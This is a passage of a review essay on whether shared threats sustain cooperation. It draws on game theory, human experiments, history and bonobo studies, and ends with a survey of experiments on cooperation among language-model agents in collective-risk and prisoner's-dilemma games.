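Payoffs stay fixed in all these models, but Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let them change in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*. Each player in a population of 100 inherits a strategy, a cost of helping and a benefit from being helped. The benefit rises with the cost, as when partners take on larger projects. In their main example, helping starts with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, and each additional unit of cost adds 1.25 to the benefit.

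| Cost of helping | Benefit from being helped | Gain if both help | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.4 |

While almost everyone cooperates, players with higher stakes earn more because the gain from mutual help grows, but the benefit per unit of cost falls. The pairs in this model play forever, and as this ratio falls, fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion. If the game could end after any round, the continuation probability needed for cooperation would rise from 33% to 70%. Defection eventually takes over, and the average player often ends up poorer than at the start, although the reward for mutual help is higher than ever.

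Whether cooperation survives depends on how its costs and benefits are linked. Stewart and Plotkin found that it survives if benefits can grow without higher costs. If costs rise faster than benefits, cooperation becomes more common but brings smaller rewards. When they let exploited players recover part of their losses, populations left the prisoner's dilemma and began taking turns helping. They suggest that marine bacteria may be a natural example. Some release molecules that gather iron, which neighbouring bacteria can also use, while many others take the iron without releasing any molecules.

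### Counting only the survivors

Kristian Rönn, a writer on evolutionary traps, argues in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* that people overestimate the strength of cooperation because populations that collapse in nature, unlike simulated ones, may leave no trace. He imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. A gene for reckless consumption keeps appearing, and sooner or later its carriers use up everything in the room. If a sixth of the remaining rooms die out in each generation, about one is left after 126 generations. Its inhabitants would look back on a long, stable history and think their way of life was safe, although they had survived by luck.

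Rönn supports this with cases in which selection destroyed a population. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* forms colonies to survive starvation, and individuals that take from the colony without contributing can evolve and drive it extinct. He admits that he does not know how fragile life is, and that nobody can know without finding life on other planets. In a reply to a reader, he said that one of the best arguments against his hypothesis is that life may be too varied for one destructive mutation to kill all of it.

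His argument is a good reason not to infer from the long history of ants or cells that cooperation usually lasts. It is weaker where researchers can count the failures. Ostrom, for example, also studied fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had failed to cooperate. Survivorship bias also affects the evidence that enemies make groups cooperate, since the peoples who left a record of their wars are mostly those who survived them.

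### What lengthens the cooperative periods

Defenders of the fourth view can accept the cycles and argue that in real populations the cooperative part lasts a long time. One reason might be that people make mistakes. The ability to retaliate disappears in the cycle because nobody uses it. If players sometimes defect by accident, those who retaliate earn different amounts from those who don't, and selection can act on the difference. Boyd showed in 1989 that a strategy can be evolutionarily stable in the repeated game when players make mistakes.

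But mistakes also damage cooperation. If one of two tit-for-tat players slips, they take turns retaliating, and with occasional slips their long-run average falls from 3 to 2.25. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a remedy in 1993. Their player repeats his last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. After a slip, two such players defect together once and then return to cooperating. With the usual payoffs, though, this is too lenient. A deliberate defection brings 5 and then 1, the same as two rounds of cooperation, so any chance that the second round never comes makes defecting worthwhile. Very rare mistakes are no help either, since Graser and colleagues cite a result that they hardly affect which strategies evolve. (In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund also found populations in which the level of cooperation jumped about irregularly.)

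Partner choice makes a population more likely to recover if a defector appears while unconditional cooperators are still becoming more common by chance, because the players who leave the defector soon find each other. It also helps populations escape universal defection faster. Players who defect and leave earn the same as other defectors, so they can become common by chance. Once these players are common, someone who stays after a round of mutual defection, and cooperates if the partner has stayed too, can prosper. Even so, Graser and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in their model remains open to indirect invasion.

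Population structure may contribute the most to cooperation. When van Veelen and colleagues made players slightly more likely to meet others with the same strategy, repeated play led to high levels of cooperation. This fits Axelrod's calculation that reciprocators can spread among defectors if about 5% of their games are with each other. Families and villages provide such structure without an enemy, and *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that people also create it by choosing their partners. Competition between groups also prolonged cooperation in the simulations of Efferson and colleagues, but relying on that result brings rival groups back into the explanation.

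An outside danger might even make the decay worse. If the danger makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does, defectors die out without anyone retaliating, and nothing stops unconditional cooperators from replacing players who can retaliate. The longer the danger lasts, the fewer of those players may be left when it ends.

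## How people and apes behave when a threat rises, ends or is absent

The four views predict different responses when a group's circumstances change. If cooperation depends on rivals, people should help their own group more when a rival appears and less after it leaves. If any shared danger is enough, a broken water supply should prompt as much help as a rival does, and people should help everyone in danger. If punishment or repeated dealings can sustain cooperation, it should outlast the threat as long as members can still punish each other or expect to keep meeting.

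### Contests in the laboratory

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, had 192 students in Finland play two versions of a public goods game in groups of four. In the ordinary version, each student had 20 tokens a round, and the experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so a student who contributed one token got half a token back. In the contest version, the experimenters then paired the groups at random, and the group that had earned less paid the other twice the difference. This returned another half token to the student for each token contributed, so contributing brought neither a loss nor a profit.

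Over ten rounds, students earned an average of 333 tokens with the contest and 251 without it. Each token contributed raised the players' total earnings by one token, so students must have contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round with the contest and about 5 without it. Contributions fell from round to round without the contest but stayed nearly constant with it. Punishment and reciprocity cannot explain the difference, because the students were anonymous and changed groups every round. With the contest, students also reported more anger at members who gave less than they did, by 14 points on a 100-point scale.

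In the contest, each token a student contributed gave each of their three partners one token and took half a token from each of the four members of the other group. So we cannot tell whether the students wanted to help their own group or beat the other one. If all groups contribute equally, though, these transfers cancel out and everybody gains.

The contest worked at least partly because contributing no longer meant a loss, and that does not require a rival group. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, comment on an experiment by Matthew Jordan, Jillian Jordan and David Rand in which groups that only had to reach a fixed threshold cooperated as much as groups that had to beat another group. Danger is not necessary either. *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* describes several contests for prizes that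 also raised contributions, including one in which all the groups could share first place.

Contests with harsher penalties also increase cooperation. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) found very high contributions when the lowest-earning groups had to leave the game. Together, these experiments support the second view more than the first, but they suggest that a shared reward can have the same effect as a shared danger.

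### Robbers Cave

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested whether a common problem could unite hostile groups. In 1954 he and his colleagues took 22 eleven-year-old boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups, which at first did not know about each other. After about a week, the staff announced a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups, which called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films did not reduce the hostility.

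The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water stopped running, and a truck would not start until the boys pulled it with a rope. They also pooled their money to hire a film. Before these tasks, Eagles made up about 6% of the friends the Rattlers named, and afterwards they made up 36%. The share of Rattlers among the friends the Eagles named rose from about 8% to 23%. The boys cooperated with outsiders once both groups needed the same thing, even when it was a treat like the film and not relief from a danger of sorts like the lack of water.

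Sherif had tried to unite two hostile groups of boys against a common enemy at an earlier camp in 1949, where they formed a joint softball team to play boys from outside. This brought them together for a while, but he thought it was a poor remedy because it replaced a small conflict with a larger one.

Critics doubt that the boys' hostility arose as naturally as Sherif suggested. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the writer Gina Perry used his archive to reconstruct a camp he abandoned in 1953. The boys there had made friends before the staff split them up. The staff secretly took clothes and damaged belongings to start a feud, but the boys worked out that adults were responsible and stayed on good terms. The psychologist Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the adults at Robbers Cave were a third group, with power over the other two. The study also had no comparison group. Sherif showed that rivalry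 can divide boys and that a shared problem can reunite them, but the 1953 camp suggests that existing friendships can withstand rivalry, as the fourth view would predict.

### People who have lived through war

Because researchers cannot assign people to experience war, they compare people whom a war affected differently. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reanalysed 16 such studies from Sierra Leone, Uganda, Nepal, Georgia and elsewhere. The table compares people who had suffered violence, or whose families or communities had, with others in the same society. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary.

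| Behaviour | Difference |
|---|---|
| **Generosity and cooperation in games, own group** | about 0.25 |
| **Generosity and cooperation in games, outsiders** | 0.04 |
| **Leading or taking part in community affairs** | 0.17 |
| **Belonging to local groups** | 0.12 |
| **Voting** | −0.01 |
| **Stated trust in others** | −0.04 |

A difference of 0.25 means that the average person exposed to violence was more cooperative than about 60% of people who were not exposed. It is the only statistically reliable difference in the table. In Sierra Leone, victims were 23 percentage points less selfish than other people towards partners from their own village, but the violence made no difference to how they treated people from a distant village. Young footballers there who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and got more yellow and red cards.

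Choi and Bowles's theory of parochial altruism would predict this pattern, although the violence did not make people meaner to outsiders in the games, which only four of the estimates measured. But Bauer and colleagues found that cooperation rose at least as much among victims of ordinary crime, which suggests that conflict between groups may not be the cause.

Another explanation is that people who have lost their property depend more on their neighbours, so they have reason to invest in those relationships. That would support the fourth view. This explanation fits the community work better than the games, in which players were anonymous and many could expect nothing in return.

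Attackers may also have targeted prominent and cooperative families, and the least cooperative people may have moved away. To address this, some researchers compared people within the same village or studied those who were too young to lead their communities before the war. The results were similar, but Bauer and colleagues accept that these methods cannot rule out the problem.

### When a threat divides

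In a 1976 review of earlier research, the political scientist Arthur Stein concluded that outside conflict unites a group only if the group already has some cohesion, the conflict threatens all of its members, and they believe that acting together can help. The group also needs leaders who can respond to the threat and enforce discipline among the members.

The civil war in Tajikistan in the 1990s did not meet these conditions, because neighbours often fought neighbours. Bauer and colleagues report that more than a decade later, victims trusted anonymous partners from their own village less than other people did, particularly where the opposing sides lived close together. Victims had still joined more local groups than others, perhaps because they could choose their company there.

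Many American commentators have argued that the two main parties grew hostile because the Soviet Union collapsed, and that fear of China might reunite them. The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested this idea in 2021 with three kinds of evidence:

1. She measured how accurately a computer program could predict legislators' party from the words they used about a foreign adversary. If the parties agree, this should be hard. Across 71 security crises since 1873, a crisis made little consistent difference.
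2. She compared how Democrats and Republicans rated the president in 1,457 opinion polls. The gap narrowed slightly during crises, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but half of this effect had gone by the next poll, usually a week or two later.
3. She gave some of 2,500 Americans a warning about China. When the warning came from nonpartisan experts, the parties' views of the danger moved closer together. When it came from the Trump administration, the gap between them was twice as large as among people who had read no warning. Neither version made people noticeably warmer towards the other party.

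Other researchers repeated the survey experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023, when most people in both parties already saw China as a threat. This time, support for tougher policies towards China rose about equally in both parties, whether the warning came from experts, Trump or Biden. But on four measures, participants disliked the other party as much as before. A threat can evidently make people agree about an enemy without improving their relations with each other.

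*Facing Common Threats in a Polarized Environment*, a 2025 simulation of how opinions spread, suggests that a common threat can push two groups further apart, even when they want the same things, if their views are already far apart and people take their opinions largely from others. Groups that start closer together can reach agreement.

None of these findings measure cooperation directly, since people can dislike the other party and still pay taxes or fight beside its members. But they give some reason to doubt that an enemy will unite a divided country. People may feel more attached to their country when it is threatened, but PoliSciData's *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility* summarises research by Nicholas Sambanis that attributes most of the increase to hostility towards outsiders.

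### After the danger has passed

Ayelet Gneezy and Daniel Fessler had older Israelis play games with money before, during and after the war with Hezbollah, which lasted about a month in the summer of 2006. In one game, a player could reject an unfair division of money, leaving both players with nothing. In another, the first player could send up to $50 to a second player, who received three times that amount and could return any part of it.

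According to *War's Cost* in Live Science, second players in peacetime returned about the same proportion no matter how much they received. During the war, first players who sent only a few dollars got back about 25%, while those who sent the full $50 got back 150% of it, or half of the tripled sum. Players were also more willing to give up money to punish an uncooperative partner. Both effects disappeared after the war.

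So the war changed how strictly people rewarded and punished each other. The third view also relies on reward and punishment, but here their strength depended on an external threat. The evidence is thin, though. Bauer and colleagues note that the study had only 50 participants and that anything else that changed in those months could have caused the difference.

Their own analysis covered studies carried out between six months and about thirteen years after the violence, and they found no sign that its effect fades. This need not contradict the Israeli result, because they compared victims with other people who had lived through the same war. If the war made everyone more cooperative for a while, the comparison would not reveal it. The additional effect of having suffered personally did last, and it is hard to explain by a present danger unless victims still felt less safe than their neighbours.

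### Two alliances

Alliances between states offer a larger but uncontrolled test. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together from 1941 to 1945 despite deep distrust. Less than two years after Germany surrendered, President Truman asked Congress for money to contain Soviet influence, and in 1948 Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

Realists, who explain alliances by power and danger, see the split between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second World War as what happens when a common enemy is defeated. Kenneth Waltz argued that once only two great powers remained, each was bound to see the other as its chief danger. Some historians give more weight to what the governments wanted. William Appleman Williams blamed the American push for open markets, while John Lewis Gaddis came to place most of the blame on Stalin.

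The allies' victory also created a new threat, since it left their armies facing each other across Germany. That makes it hard to say whether the alliance broke up because the old danger had gone or because a new one had appeared. The governments knew they would have to keep dealing with each other, but the alliance still broke up. They continued to cooperate on some matters, such as the Nuremberg trials.

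NATO is the usual counterexample to the claim that an alliance ends when the threat does. Twelve Western states founded it in 1949, mainly to deter the Soviet Union. When that threat receded, the political scientist John Mearsheimer expected the alliance to lose its purpose, and Kenneth Waltz predicted in 1993 that it would not last many more years. Instead it grew from 16 members when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 to 32 in 2024.

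Robert McCalla and Celeste Wallander attribute NATO's survival to its institutions. It already had a headquarters, a joint command and habits of consultation, and adapting these to new tasks, such as peacekeeping in the Balkans, was easier than building new ones. The wartime alliance had little of this. Waltz replied that NATO survived because the United States wanted to keep its influence over European policy. Others stress that the members were mostly democracies that trusted each other. Countries such as Poland and Estonia joined largely because, for them, the danger from Russia had never quite gone away.

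NATO survived the end of the Cold War, but its European members cut their defence spending from about 3% of national income in the late 1980s to about 1.5% in 2014. Some were probably relying on the United States, though a smaller threat also calls for less defence, so the cuts do not necessarily mean they were shirking. NATO's survival shows that an organisation can outlive its first opponent, but it is weaker evidence that members will keep making the same sacrifices.

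### Bonobos and their neighbours

Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, but researchers have never seen a meeting between bonobo groups turn deadly. In *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, Samuni and Surbeck (2023) studied two communities with overlapping ranges in the Congo. According to the Harvard Gazette (2023), the researchers and local trackers recorded how 31 adults shared food, groomed each other and joined forces against a common opponent.

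The two bonobo communities met nearly 100 times in two years and spent a fifth of the time together. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that 10% of more than 3,700 grooming sessions were between members of different communities, as were 15% of the partnerships against a third bonobo and 6% of the cases of food sharing. If the bonobos groomed as often when the communities were apart as when they met, about half of the grooming during meetings must have been between communities. The communities did not merge. The New York Times (2023) reports that one hunted small antelopes and the other squirrels, and that the researchers found no offspring with parents from both.

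Bonobos tended to help outsiders who were likely to return the favour. This supports the fourth view and counts against the idea that apes cooperate within their group only because deadly neighbours force them to. Ecology may explain why bonobos can help outsiders. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions that bonobos and chimpanzees may differ because of how easily a group can defend its food.

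The same paper also describes more aggression and higher levels of a stress hormone when bonobo groups meet. *Increased alertness and moderate ingroup cohesion in bonobos' response to outgroup cues* (Brooks, van Heijst and colleagues, 2024) found that bonobos became more alert and somewhat more cohesive when they noticed signs of another group. They may therefore have a weak form of the response to rivals that the first view describes. In AFP's *Good neighbors* (2023), the anthropologist Joan Silk warns against using bonobos alone to reconstruct human ancestors, since chimpanzees are more like people in some ways, such as their hunting and tool use.

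### Neighbours who do not fight

Some human societies also live beside each other without war, though the experiment in Papua New Guinea showed that people in other societies can be generous to outsiders too. *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (Fry, Souillac and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 "peace systems", which are clusters of neighbouring societies that do not fight each other, with 30 randomly chosen societies and their neighbours. One peace system consists of ten tribes on the upper Xingu River in Brazil, who speak languages from four different groups but trade, intermarry and hold ceremonies together.

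The researchers rated each case from 1 to 4 on features that might encourage peace. The peace systems averaged 3.7 for values and norms against war, compared with 2.8 for the other societies. For economic dependence on each other, the averages were 3.3 and 2.4. Shared governing institutions were only slightly stronger in the peace systems, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results fit the fourth view better than the third, although neighbours can punish each other without a common government.

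The cause of the peace is less clear. People who have not fought their neighbours for generations may come to disapprove of fighting them, so the norms could result from the peace. Fry and colleagues also think that trade usually developed after peace had begun. The nations of the Iroquois Confederacy, for example, hardly traded with each other before they gave up their feuds. The European Union is the only clear case in the sample where leaders deliberately promoted economic ties to create peace.

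A peace system can still have enemies elsewhere, and the sample includes the United States since 1865, which has fought many foreign wars. Where the history is known, a common danger often helped to start the system. Fear of Austria encouraged the Italian states to unite, and Georgia was quick to ratify the American Constitution when it bordered Spanish territory and powerful Native American nations. A sense of being one people developed only later. The Xingu tribes were already at peace when anthropologists first described them, so nobody knows whether a common danger helped to start their peace.

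## Whether language-model agents cooperate more under threat

Researchers can put the same AI agents through a game many times and change only the danger, which they can't do with the history of the Xingu tribes. If a threat makes the agents cooperate, they should give more as the threat grows and less when it is absent.

### Eleven levels of danger

Huynh and colleagues ran this test with the collective-risk dilemma, under the same rules as Milinski and colleagues' experiment with people. They used five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers, each from a different provider. In each game, six copies of one model started with 40 units each and could see what everyone had paid in earlier rounds. They ran ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0% to 100%. The table shows the average payment per player at four of these levels, and the share of games across all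 eleven levels that reached the target. Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 in each of the ten rounds.

| Model | No risk | 10% | 50% | 90% | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% |
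| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% |

When the risk is 10%, a group is better off keeping its money, but every model still paid about 18 or more. Milinski and colleagues' human players responded more to the level of risk, and hardly any of their groups reached the target unless the risk was high. Among the models, only Grok paid noticeably more at 90% than at 10%, and most of that difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the games with the same prompt.

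Extreme caution could explain why the models paid at low risk. At 10% risk, a player in effect chooses between a certain 20 units and a 90% chance of 40. The certain 20 is the better choice for a player who values 40 units less than 1.11 times as much as 20, assuming that ending with nothing has zero value. But caution can't explain paying at zero risk, where the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40. Paying doesn't help the other players either, since nobody's savings are in danger. Four of the five models still paid about as much at zero risk as at other risk levels. The fifth, Luna, varied its payments according to whether there was any risk, but not how high the risk was.

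The models kept paying even when they answered that paying nothing would earn more, so they had not simply misread the rules. In separate questions that did not affect the game, the researchers asked one player whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target would earn more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku always answered correctly, Gemini did so 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At 10% risk, 97% of these three models' answers in the first half of the game favoured paying nothing. The players who gave those answers still paid an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk, and 20.3 at 90%.

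### Changing the words and the goal

The original prompt used the words "climate account" for the pool, "must" for the group's need to reach the target and "disaster" for the loss. It did not tell the players what to aim for. Huynh and colleagues tried neutral wording, then added an opening paragraph saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average payments.

| Model | Neutral words, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% | Goal stated, 90% |
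|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Changing only the wording, from alarming to neutral, made little difference to contributions. At 10% and 90% risk, every model except Grok contributed within about half a unit of what it had before, and Grok contributed more. So the alarming language was not the reason the models contributed.

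Given a selfish goal, Claude Haiku and Gemini stopped paying when there was no risk, but went back to paying the equal share at a risk of only 10%. Only Luna moved from a low payment at low risk to the equal share at high risk. Four of the five models now paid more when there was a danger than when there was none, which is some evidence that any shared danger can produce cooperation. But the researchers tested only one wording of the selfish goal and no goal of helping the group, so the change may have come from having any clear goal.

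When the prompt states no goal, the results look more like a default than a response to danger. Huynh and colleagues use "default" to describe a pattern of behaviour and make no claim about the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may have taught the models to contribute their share unless told otherwise. Alternatively, the models may choose an equal split because it is the obvious option. Gemini kept choosing it after the researchers deleted the two phrases in the prompt that hinted at it. The experiment did not compare models before and after training, so neither explanation is established. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that models cooperate more as the stakes rise in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so payoff size may matter more in other games.

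### Once the group is safe

In some games, the pool reached the target of 120 units before the last round, which removed the danger while players could still contribute. When this happened with Claude Haiku, 89% of players contributed nothing in the last round, compared with 12% when the group was still short of the target. Grok's groups typically reached the target around the seventh round, and each player then contributed another 13 units on average for no benefit.

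Further payments would have helped nobody, so Claude Haiku's behaviour is sensible and does not mean that its cooperation had collapsed. A better test of what happens after a threat would let the agents give up something of their own to help each other once they are safe.

The researchers also tested each model with five scripted partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments, while the level of risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type. But the models did not behave like reciprocators, so this is only weak support for the view that cooperation rests on dealings between partners. Luna paid less when its partners were generous, and Qwen3 paid more when its partners gave nothing. In that case Qwen3 paid about 30 units in all, including 12 after the target was out of reach.

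### One partner who stops early

Qwen3's groups almost always failed because its players paid 2 in nearly every round until the last, when 95% of them paid nothing. They were as likely to pay nothing in that round when the group needed their money as when it didn't.

The same habit could make a group of more reliable partners miss the target. Five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen3 usually had 108 units in the pool before the last round, so every player had to contribute 2 more. These groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas six copies of Gemini never missed it. Groups with five copies of Luna and one of Qwen3 reached it in 9 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok could make up the shortfall because they tended to contribute more than they had to. One copy of Grok could even make up the shortfall from five copies of Qwen3, and these groups reached the target in 25 of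 30 games.

Of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen3, 298 would have reached the target if the Qwen3 players had contributed 2 instead of nothing in the last round and everyone else had acted as before. An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself may therefore fail to cooperate with others, even when they all face the same danger. Huynh and colleagues cite a similar finding from CoopEval, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, that cooperation based on repeated interaction weakens when partners differ.

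### Which model spreads

The models hardly adapted to the danger, but selection among them could still favour cooperative ones. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from the games to simulate a population in which agents are more likely to copy the model of another agent the more it earns. Occasionally, an agent with a new model enters.

If the population consists of just six agents who all play together, Qwen3 does best. In the long run, it makes up the whole population 89% of the time when the risk is 10%, 66% when it is 50% and 47% when it is 90%. At 90% risk, the selected populations reach the target in only 47% of games, compared with 76% if a model were picked at random.

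With 30 agents who meet in random groups of six, Qwen3 still wins at 10% risk, but Gemini takes over almost completely at 50% and 90%. At 90% risk, a single copy of Qwen3 is less likely to spread in this larger population because most copies of Gemini don't play with it. When it plays with five copies of Gemini, it earns 9.5 on average and each of them earns 9.2. If these six are the whole population, Qwen3 earns the most, and the others will tend to copy it. In a population of 30, each copy of Gemini has only a 5 in 29 chance of playing with Qwen3. It earns 20 in its other games, so it averages about 18.1 and has little reason to copy an agent that earns 9.5.

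An agent that damages its own group can therefore spread if it only has to outdo the other members, but not if groups without it do well. Gemini already wins at a risk of 90% with seven agents, and at 50% with eight. The researchers found the same winners with stronger selection and in larger populations, but weak selection or a different set of models can change the result. At low risk, keeping all one's money would have been best, but none of the five models did that, so selection could not favor it.

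### Team rivalry

Rivalry between groups might affect language-model agents more than a shared risk does. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this with three small models. Their experiment follows Efferson and colleagues' theory that cooperation is strongest when repeated dealings and competition between groups occur together. Six copies of one model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, under three conditions:

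1. With repetition only, everyone played everyone else, and each agent's goal was the highest personal score.
2. With rivalry only, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. Their goal was the highest team score.
3. With both, they had teams but played everyone, including their own teammates. Their goal was to have both the highest team score and the highest personal score.

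The table shows how often the agents cooperated, with the rate for the first move of each match in brackets.

| Model | Repetition only | Rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| **Phi-4 reasoning** | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when Tonini and Galke combined repetition with rivalry, as the theory predicts. Cogito cooperated most with rivalry alone. The researchers think this may be because Cogito understood the game less well, since it did worse on questions about the rules and its opponent's behaviour.

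The rise in the other two models is weak evidence for an effect of rivalry, because the instructions about goals changed at the same time. Suppose an agent playing a teammate wants the highest team score. If the teammate cooperates, the team earns 6 points when the agent cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the teammate defects, the team earns 5 points when the agent cooperates and only 2 when it defects. Cooperating is better for the team either way, so the agent faces no dilemma, even without a rival team. The condition with rivalry alone had no matches between teammates, and Tonini and Galke found that most of the rise in the combined condition came from such matches.

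The first moves are more interesting because the agents did not yet know whom they were playing. But in the combined condition, two of an agent's five opponents were teammates, so an unknown opponent was more likely to be someone whose points counted for the agent's team. Rivalry alone did not raise first-move cooperation in either Qwen3 or Phi-4. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require comparing agents that all pursue a team score and play their teammates, some with a rival team and some without.

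### Agents that can run out of energy

A goal and a danger can also have a combined effect, as Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli found in *The Energy Society* (2026), using a simulation with five small models. Each agent uses energy for every piece of text it generates, with larger models using more, and gains energy by answering exam questions correctly. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent gives it energy. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total.

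In the main version, the two largest models ran out of energy in every run. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated. With the group goal, four of the five models donated. Donations made up between 3% and 29% of their actions and went almost entirely to the two largest models. The model that donated most also ran out of energy in two of five runs. When the researchers then deducted the same amount of energy from every model for text, no agent shut down, and none donated under either goal.

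The agents therefore helped only if their goal was the group's energy and an agent had shut down. This is one of the clearer effects of danger in these experiments, though the danger threatened agents individually rather than the whole group at once. The help also served the goal poorly, because the two largest models earned back less than half of the energy they used, so much of what the others gave them was lost. These patterns are tentative, since each version was run only five times and the models were small by current standards, at about four to nine billion parameters.

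When Hansen and colleagues made energy harder to earn by halving the number of available questions, agents with the selfish goal still donated nothing. They also seldom attacked each other. They could spoil a question for everyone in a way that took little energy, but only one model did so, four times in all. However, agents with the selfish goal more often recommended the same question to several others, who would then have to share the reward.

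### Scarcity and trade

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports that agents cooperate most under moderate pressure. The title refers to a psychological theory that performance is best at a medium level of stress. Sixteen agents, all using the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a grid where they could gather food, trade, fight or rest. Each agent used up a set amount of food every turn and died if it ran out.

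| Food needed per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |

The number of trades rises and then falls, but it falls largely because agents died. At the highest level the game lasted only 20 turns, and the agents traded about twice as often per turn as at the lowest level. The peak comes from a single run, as do the results at every other level except the lowest, so it could be due to chance.

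Trade also differs somewhat from the cooperation that a common enemy is supposed to encourage, since both sides may gain from an exchange at once. The agents were competing for the same food, and attacks outnumbered trades at every level. In another run, Pasichnyk made food easy to get and let agents compete for chances to reproduce. That run had no attacks, but only six trades.

### Favouring one's own group without an enemy

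Language-model agents can favour their own group even when nothing threatens it. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, divided agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents then made further decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves.

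The group names had a large effect only when the agents could not keep any points for themselves. In that case GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, gave its own group 6.2 points more than the other group, but only 1.8 more when it could keep points. Seeing groups favour their own members mattered more. After ten rounds of this, GPT-4.1 mini's preference for its own group grew by another 3.8 points. The increase was between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested, and it extended to strangers with the same group name.

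Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. The agents' favouritism nearly vanished when they saw groups treat everyone equally, and they favoured the other group when they saw their own group do so. This pattern appeared in all 15 models and suggests that the agents were copying their group's behaviour. They became loyal to their own group after only a few rounds of examples, whereas Choi and Bowles's simulated people took generations of war to do so.

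Some of the newest models showed no favouritism after real interaction. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them evenly. Astra did show favouritism after reading an invented history of groups that strongly favoured their own members. Chen did not vary any external threat, so these results cannot show whether one would strengthen favouritism.

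### Prompts, small models and human writing

Small changes in wording can alter how these agents behave. A second rewording of Huynh and colleagues' prompt, which kept all the rules, cut Grok's average payment from 35.1 units to 20.6. Removing the hints about an equal split raised Qwen3's average from 18.4 to 34.7. In Chen's experiment, putting the instructions in plain prose eliminated the effect of group history on GPT-4.1 mini. Each of these changes was larger than the effect of raising the risk from 10% to 90% in the original game.

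The models may also recognise the games. People have written about the prisoner's dilemma for decades, often with the same payoffs, and about the collective-risk dilemma since 2008. Tonini and Galke called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid suggesting an answer, but kept the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent that gives its fair share may be repeating what people recommend in such games. It is probably not just imitating human players, since groups of people largely ignored a 10% risk.

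If language models learn from human writing to cooperate under threat, their cooperation may depend on whether a situation resembles a familiar story about people uniting against an enemy. They could then fail to cooperate in an unfamiliar danger where helping would be useful, or cooperate where helping achieves nothing. Programmers can avoid relying on such associations by building in a response to danger, as Kretchmer and Crandall did when they gave agents in a coalition game a fear mechanism. But we can infer little from a designed response about what language models learn from text.

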